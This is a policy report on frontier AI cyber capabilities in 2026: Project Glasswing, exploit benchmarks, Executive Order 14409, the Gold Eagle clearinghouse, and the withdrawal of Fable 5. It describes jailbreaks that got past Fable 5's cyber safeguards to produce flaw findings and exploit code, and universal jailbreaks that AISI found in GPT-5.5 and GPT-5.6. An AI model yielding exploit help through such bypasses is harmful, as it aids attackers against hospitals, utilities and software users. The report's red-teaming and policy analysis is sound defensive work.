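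The share of published flaws that attackers used fell to 1.4%, mainly because the number of published flaws rose by 45%. AI tools probably helped to find many of those flaws. The lower share does not mean that users suffered fewer attacks.

The VulnCheck report also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Anthropic had found 126 published flaws, and attackers had used only the one in Ghost. At the overall rate, attackers would have used about two, so the difference could easily be chance.

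These figures can't show whether the head start worked. They cover a period that began three months before Project Glasswing and ended about three weeks after the release of Fable 5, so most attackers had little or no time to use a model of this class. Evidence of attacks also often appears months after a flaw is published. Attacks were already rising before the project began. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly published serious flaws used in attacks had grown from 71 to 146 in 2025. A better test would compare attacks on the partners' products with attacks on similar products from other companies in the second half of 2026.

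The wave of AI-driven attacks that Project Glasswing was meant to prepare for had not arrived by mid-2026. In most cases covered by Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), attackers used AI to improve existing methods rather than to carry out whole attacks. This could mean that early repairs and restricted access helped, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested. VulnCheck leans towards the second explanation and calls AI's abilities in this area "overhyped relative to the evidence", although it thinks early access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders than attackers.

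The amount of repair work increased. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software organisations and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the Mythos Preview announcement was about 490. More people were looking for flaws by then, and the public had access to stronger models, so early access explains only part of the increase. Administrators who install patches had several times as many serious flaws to deal with, probably without a matching increase in staff.

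### Was Mythos Preview unusual?

A head start is worth most if attackers lack the ability defenders are preparing for. Schneier (2026) doubts that this was true of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, he called the claim that it found flaws better than other models "just not true". He also complained that maintainers had patched almost none of its findings and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. Withholding such details is standard practice in the industry, but it leaves outsiders unable to check many of the claims.

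In May, Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* cited AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, was comparable to Mythos Preview. It also noted that Aisle, a security company that sells a competing service, had reproduced some of Anthropic's best-known results with small, cheap models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models Aisle tried found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured in its announcement.

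The Aisle test was much easier than the original task, because the company gave each model the faulty piece of code and some background, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaw within a whole program. When Fort later gave six of the models the corrected code, only one recognised in every run that the flaw was gone. A tool that can't reliably recognise corrected code would overwhelm maintainers with false reports unless other software or people checked its work.

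Aisle has better evidence from its own bug-hunting. AISLE (2026) says it discovered 20 of the 23 new flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, between September 2025 and April 2026. Experts had examined that code for decades, so a good search system could evidently find difficult flaws without Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is about developing exploits, which is a different skill from finding flaws. To attack a program, someone needs both a flaw and an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two new tests by academic researchers. ExploitBench gives models known flaws in V8, the engine that runs website code in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of 41 flaws, while no other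 model did so for any of them with the same tools. ExploitGym includes 898 flaws in many programs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within the two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results from their test.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausibly 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests too easy to separate them.

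Epoch AI's view on finding flaws is closer to Schneier's. Partners found many more flaws after they received the model, but they also searched much harder, with up to $100 million in free use. Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined, and these gave the maintainers only one vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage for defenders was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

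If public models can find most of the same flaws, attackers could have started looking before April, and a head start in finding them protects users less than Anthropic suggests. Organisations outside the project would also have had less reason to wait for an invitation, since they could search with the models they had. But if few attackers could turn those flaws into working exploits, restricting Mythos Preview still gave defenders useful time. It would have helped more against criminals who cannot write exploits than against hostile states, which already employ people who can.

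The evidence supports both points, and they lead to similar advice about repair. Cheng and colleagues expected models of this class to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. At the pace seen so far, open-source maintainers would still have most of the reported flaws to patch by then. Governments could help without seeing models before release, either by paying for reviewers and maintainers or by pressing hospitals and utilities to install existing patches.

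## Executive Order 14409 and the US review framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 in response to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. The order created a general scheme for early government access, alongside CAISI's separate agreements with individual developers. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has two main parts. One directs agencies to strengthen the cyber defences of government and critical infrastructure. The other directs them to identify the models that would be most useful to hackers and to agree with developers on how officials can use those models early.

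### What the order asks for

The order covers models based on their hacking ability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of this ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order gives CAISI no role of its own, although the three agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

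By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.

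Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, the order does little to prepare officials for an economic shock. A model that could do most of an accountant's work but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, however much it disrupted hiring. The Treasury could test covered models on office tasks while it has access to them, but the order doesn't direct it to. A model that helped people make pathogens would also fall outside the scheme unless it was good at hacking.

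The order's first part better fits the needs that Project Glasswing revealed among defenders. It directs CISA to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws, decides which matter most and coordinates patches. However, the order provides no new money. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, even though open-source maintainers were already receiving reports of flaws much faster than they could patch them.

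Finally, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models before release.

### When the 30 days end

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The difference matters because partners may have a model for weeks before the public does. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not define "other trusted partners".

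Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April, for example, so a full 30 days of government access beforehand would have started on 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff began using the model widely. CISA would have had the model about three months earlier than it did, and officials would have had roughly 90 days before the public got a model of the same class, Fable 5.

Thirty days is a maximum, though, so a developer that gave officials two days would still comply with the order. The text also doesn't explain how to count the period if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public. Presumably the 30 days would then end on launch day.

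Nondisclosure rules that protect developers could also make early access less useful. If the rules stopped officials from warning software makers until the 30 days were over, and the public launch followed immediately, repairs would start on launch day instead of 20 days earlier as in the worked example above. With quick repair (τ = 40 days), exposure would be 40 days instead of 24. The order requires "appropriate" nondisclosure terms but leaves the details to the framework.

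### The longer period in the May draft

The White House had intended to sign an order in May but postponed it. On 20 May Axios reported that the draft asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release, and to give certain critical infrastructure providers access. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, describes the period as "up to 90 days". That wording makes 90 days the maximum rather than the minimum, so officials could have had less time with the models before release.

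The framework was voluntary in both the draft and the signed order. Most of the text also seems to have stayed the same after the postponement. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the signed order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

For a model released the way Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the cut from 90 days to 30 might have made almost no difference. The draft counted 90 days back from public release, while the order counts 30 days back from release to partners. In that case, release to partners came about two months before public release, so both periods would have started in early March.

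The cut from 90 days to 30 matters much more for a model that goes straight to the public. With 90 days and the same 10 days of learning, repairs would start 80 days before launch instead of 20. Exposure would fall from about 24 days to 5 with quick repair, and from about 181 days to 134 with slow repair (τ = 200 days). The longer period would therefore have reduced exposure most in the slow-moving sectors that a month's notice helps least. It would also have cost developers more, since three months is a long delay if a rival is about to release a similar model.

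Infrastructure operators may also have lost a defined period of early access. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the signed order encourages developers to give both the government and certain operators 30 days of access. But the order's text sets that period only for the government and doesn't specify how early partners will receive their "early access."

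### Gold Eagle

The Treasury had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse, and the White House announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, in The Record, explains how officials expect it to work. Companies and agencies submit flaws they have found through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Gold Eagle checks that the flaws are real and that nobody is already working on them. Engineers from government and industry then decide which to fix first and work on the repairs. Gold Eagle would also use closed models such as Mythos to search for more flaws.

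A good central filter would save maintainers time, because it could catch the false reports, exaggerated ratings and duplicated work that had troubled Project Glasswing.

However, Gold Eagle cannot make anyone install a patch. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, and reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is especially important because a collection of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. At launch, officials were still building a way to send details of the flaws to the affected organisations without leaking them.

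By September it was a little clearer who was doing what. In August, CISA and the Treasury had released a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with validation, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists CISA and the Treasury among the agencies managing Gold Eagle. It also notes that states and private groups were starting similar programmes, so a company with a flaw to report had several places to send it.

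Companies do not have to send anything to Gold Eagle. *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, from GovCIO Media, reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle also relied on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. That law was due to expire in September 2026, and the official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

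*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (The White House, 2026) promises patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but does not state how many flaws have been received or fixed. The experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered such promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

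Anthropic's figures for open-source software show no obvious sign that Gold Eagle has reduced the backlog. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled between May and November, and Gold Eagle was operating for most of that time. The backlog might have grown even faster without it, and Gold Eagle may have concentrated on other software. A fair test would compare how long organisations took to patch flaws that went through Gold Eagle and similar flaws that did not.

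Most of this work doesn't depend on early access. Gold Eagle can sort flaws that people found with public models, and would be useful even if every developer released its models without warning. Early access would make it more useful if officials used the 30 days to search important software with a covered model before launch and sent the results to the people who could fix it. This would require the review team and the clearinghouse to work closely together.

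### Who chooses the trusted partners

Anthropic chose the first Project Glasswing partners itself, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Under the order, developers can "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that, by July, both companies needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

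It is unclear which body has the power to decide which partners get new models. Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC, reports that Gold Eagle would create a central authority to do this. Yet the order limits the clearinghouse to handling software flaws and puts the choice of partners in the separate framework for frontier models.

Government involvement could make early access more useful. Anthropic's first group of partners included few hospitals, water utilities or power companies, and officials may know better than an AI company which of these would cause the most harm if they failed. It would be a clear benefit if officials added a hospital network that Anthropic had overlooked and the network fixed serious flaws before Fable 5 came out.

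But approval also takes time, and defenders can't use the model while they wait. A list of the partners that officials added, removed or delayed would help show which effect was larger. Neither such a list nor the criteria for choosing partners has been published.

Allies faced the same uncertainty. In August, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The question became more urgent in September, when the White House asked to put American agencies ahead of Britain's AISI. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the issues the secrecy left unresolved.

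### A framework shown only to companies

The White House said on 3 August that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with companies at the White House, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among those present. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The public knows the framework's contents only from people who described them to reporters.

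By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Axios reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is broader than the order's because national security risks could include biological weapons, but narrower because it covers only closed models, a limit the order does not set. The classified cyber threshold may still settle individual cases, but a developer that cannot see the threshold has to ask whether its model is covered.

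Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more likely to hold for the public version, but leaves the developer less time to change the model after officials see it.

Under the reported security rules, models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited" in their access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, so the framework would restrict internal use, which earlier proposals had mostly ignored. The word could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when a developer hands over a model. Nolan's reading would make a review far more disruptive for the developer, because a company that uses its new model to write code would have to stop or cut back for up to a month.

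Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review together. They might notice more than a single agency would, but somebody still has to decide when a result is serious enough to warn a bank or a utility, and the published reports don't identify that person.

The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and again when Conner wrote about it on 13 October.

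### Open-weight models and the NSA

The framework's most important exemption is for open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release. On the day officials told companies about the exemption, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov, 2026) points out that this raises the question of how the government will assess the risks of the technology it is promoting.

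Early access is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because any precautions against an open-weight model's risks have to come before release. But including Chinese models in the framework would have achieved very little. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The framework depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and Chinese companies have little reason to. American officials can download those models on launch day like everyone else, so testing them after release is the main option.

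Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models follow closed ones by about eight months, so reviews of closed American models still give some warning about open ones. The exemption therefore matters most when an American company releases an open-weight model near the frontier. Without the exemption, the company might have agreed to an early review, and officials could have had weeks with the model before its release, after which nobody could recall it.

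American open-weight developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Some people told Nolan that facing fewer regulatory obstacles could let companies catch up with the leaders. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The NSA wants broader access than the framework reportedly provides. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agency was holding extensive discussions with leading developers, though Kosiba did not name them. Wider testing would help the agency compare models and notice when a cheaper one matched the most capable. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it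 could use a capable hacking model for espionage as well as for warning American hospitals. The order doesn't specify how the agency should balance espionage and defense.

### Is the scheme really voluntary?

Critics on the left and the right argue that the framework has become a licensing system in practice. The fullest argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It points out that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a rival's models forced offline may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration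 was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

The administration responds that participation is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. The Next Web concluded from the signed text that companies could decline without penalty. In June the White House publicly urged Meta to join the reviews that its competitors had accepted, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). This put pressure on Meta, but it also suggests that a large developer had so far stayed out of the reviews.

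The clause on licensing gives developers limited protection. It says only that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it leaves other legal powers, such as export controls, in place. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue for a breach of this clause, although it could challenge the export controls themselves.

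Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects to the earlier step of labeling a model a covered frontier model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him saying that the label "isn't voluntary at all", because the NSA applies it using a classified test that developers cannot see or contest. This is less of a problem for an unreleased model, since the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test it. Once a model is on sale, the agency can test it without asking the developer. The order attaches no duties to the label, but an official finding that a product is unusually dangerous could still affect its customers or provide grounds for export controls.

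Other critics think the government needs more formal power. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the June restrictions showed the voluntary approach failing, and calls for the kind of review body that the order was written to avoid. It warns that unpredictable interruptions push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, along with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

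A legal duty on companies to provide access would make officials' access more dependable, and clear limits on the power to block a release might make companies more candid. The present arrangement gives officials neither advantage. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a case in which a leading company declined a review, released its model and suffered no retaliation.

### What the secrecy protects

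The NSA has a clear reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry American officials most. That reason does not justify withholding the rules about deadlines, confidentiality or the choice of partners. The order does not require publication, and the White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its decision not to publish. Constantin reports that the administration said it was talking to "many more" partners than the three companies that had commented on the draft.

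Companies that have seen the framework have an advantage because they know what officials will ask for and can plan their launches around it, while a smaller developer close to the threshold has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication in September, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The advantage over a developer whose models are far below the frontier is probably small, since no review would apply to that developer, but it grows as the developer catches up.

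Secrecy could also hide political favours. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases but offers no evidence that either has happened. In one, the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. In the other, it delays a model to help a rival company in which the president's family has invested. Without a public list of partners or reasons for decisions, outsiders would have trouble discovering such favours or disproving a false accusation. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has gone to court over the secrecy.

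Members of Congress have raised related concerns. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration in June about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing test results. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) notes that these reports came soon after the order set up a classified process for assessing models.

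The two changes together make the scheme very hard to evaluate from outside. To find out whether it helps, an evaluator would need to know how many models officials have reviewed, how long before launch they received each one, whom they warned and what those people then did. The government could publish this information as yearly totals without revealing how to attack anything.

### Proposals for outside checks

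In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would keep the order's basic design. The first would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The research centres are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

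This would provide a useful technical check, but the centres are more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. One of the suggested centres, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, also helped to build Gold Eagle's platform. The federation admits that another assessor would need extra time and resources. That time could be a serious loss if it came out of a 30-day review. The centres would therefore do better to check the tests and the threshold in advance, and to examine individual models only when they are disputed.

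The federation's second proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or the supplier of a water utility's software could see whether it qualified and what security it needed to receive a model. It could start preparing before the next covered model existed, leaving more of the lead time for finding and fixing flaws. Published criteria would also let outsiders ask why an organisation that met them had been refused.

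## Fable 5 withdrawn after launch and GPT-5.6 restricted at launch

In June 2026, before the framework under Executive Order 14409 was ready, the US government intervened in two frontier model releases. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before launch. The cases let us compare intervention after a release with intervention before one. But officials had advance notice of both models, so the cases do not show what happens when a government has no early access.

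### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners the same day. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent on Thursday to warn that people could jailbreak the models. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials could have asked for it before the launch.

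On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without specifying the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

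The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts may be partly right, since Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to fix it.

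Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown.

### What officials had seen before launch

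Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's staff spent a combined total of thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic does not name the American agency involved or say how many of the hours were the government's.

A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release on 9 June and that officials did not object. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Officials complain that the company failed to "honor" the executive order. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described the launch to Anthropic as the order's first test case. But the order was only a week old, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

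According to Anthropic, the government had early access, yet the launch still ended in an emergency. One reason is that testers had concentrated on looking for a universal jailbreak, which would have been more serious, and did not find one. Anthropic says Amazon's technique was much narrower, and the company had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably exist. Testers could have seen similar bypasses beforehand and thought them too minor to delay the release.

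Many more people could also look for flaws once the model was public. AISI and the American testers had a few weeks but far fewer people. Amazon found a workaround within two days, and Fox Business reports that the five other companies had found one too.

The government also had no agreed rule for how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would stop a release, so officials who saw the test results in May could not tell Anthropic what would later count as grounds for withdrawal. The people who tested the model may not have been the ones who decided to remove it. Two weeks later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. He may have concluded that too few of them had examined Fable 5.

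### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration's case rests partly on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had described the Mythos models as unusually dangerous and relied on safeguards to make Fable 5 suitable for the public. If people could bypass those safeguards, they might gain the abilities Anthropic had held back in April. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly argues that an easily jailbroken Fable could pose risks that would justify government intervention if they came from another technology. Sacks accused the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", in comments quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

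Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. With Amazon's technique, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

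This is strong evidence if the comparison was fair. It would be less convincing if the weaker models had more help than Fable 5, as the models in Aisle's test of the FreeBSD flaw did. Anthropic also had a stake in the result. But the government has not published any evidence that contradicts it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

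The government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, according to a Semafor report cited by Nolan, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so the records from those three days might have helped test the suspicion.

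Anthropic also objected that no company could meet the government's standard. It believes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supports this objection. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, but the US government did not order the model's withdrawal. An administration official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos posed this kind of threat. That is a reason to treat Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 differently, unless the Fable 5 jailbreak unlocked only what GPT-5.5 could already do.

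After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could discover it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the last, since several companies apparently got past the safeguards within days. Officials and developers could still disagree about how to combine the scores, but they would at least be discussing the same criteria. A government that had agreed to such a scale before 9 June could have used it to assess Amazon's report on the Thursday night.

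### Export controls on an online service

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreigners in the US. Commerce imposed them on Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

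Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the directive. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services, but Commerce had never used that rule to require a licence for foreigners everywhere.

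The directive also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Since 2009, Commerce had concluded in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the directive. It had built its product on Fable 5, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted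 the directive a week later, which restored Legion's access to Fable 5 but did not settle whether the directive had been lawful.

Export law was a poor fit for the problem. Officials used the law they had, but it was not designed for recalling a product. The directive left Americans free to use the model, even though a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

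Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It says the directive did not meet that standard because the letter gave no specific details of the concern and officials described the evidence only verbally.

A process that took weeks would be useless in an emergency, because a dangerous jailbreak could do serious harm in hours. But a law could allow an immediate order that expired after a few days unless officials gave the company their evidence and a court agreed to extend it. The Center for American Progress has proposed a similar temporary power. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change under existing law, in which Commerce would publish technical limits above which a model needs a licence. Developers would then know the threshold in advance,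 although courts might still have to decide whether remote use counts as an export.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 shutdown, and the White House had previewed the model's abilities. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and the administration's wish to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards, but did not mention a particular flaw.

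The restricted preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a milder government role, saying that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and objected to making it the "long-term default" because the restriction kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

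CAISI then did further testing. Axios reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed there to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government's request probably delayed the release by about those 13 days, since OpenAI says it started with a limited preview only because the government asked. By 9 July, officials had known about the model for at least 27 days, close to the 30-day maximum in the executive order.

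The extra 13 days brought no clear improvement. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's technical report says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported. But AISI had done the same kind of testing for earlier models, and some or all of these rounds may have come before the preview. Transformer noted in July that the technical report lists no vulnerabilities found by CAISI.

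OpenAI also seems to have done most of its own automated search for universal jailbreaks before the restriction began. It announced on 26 June that the search had used over 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the public launch, gives the same figure. The preview could still have been useful in less visible ways, such as showing where the new safeguards blocked legitimate work. CAISI may also have confirmed that earlier repairs held, or found flaws that OpenAI could not disclose.

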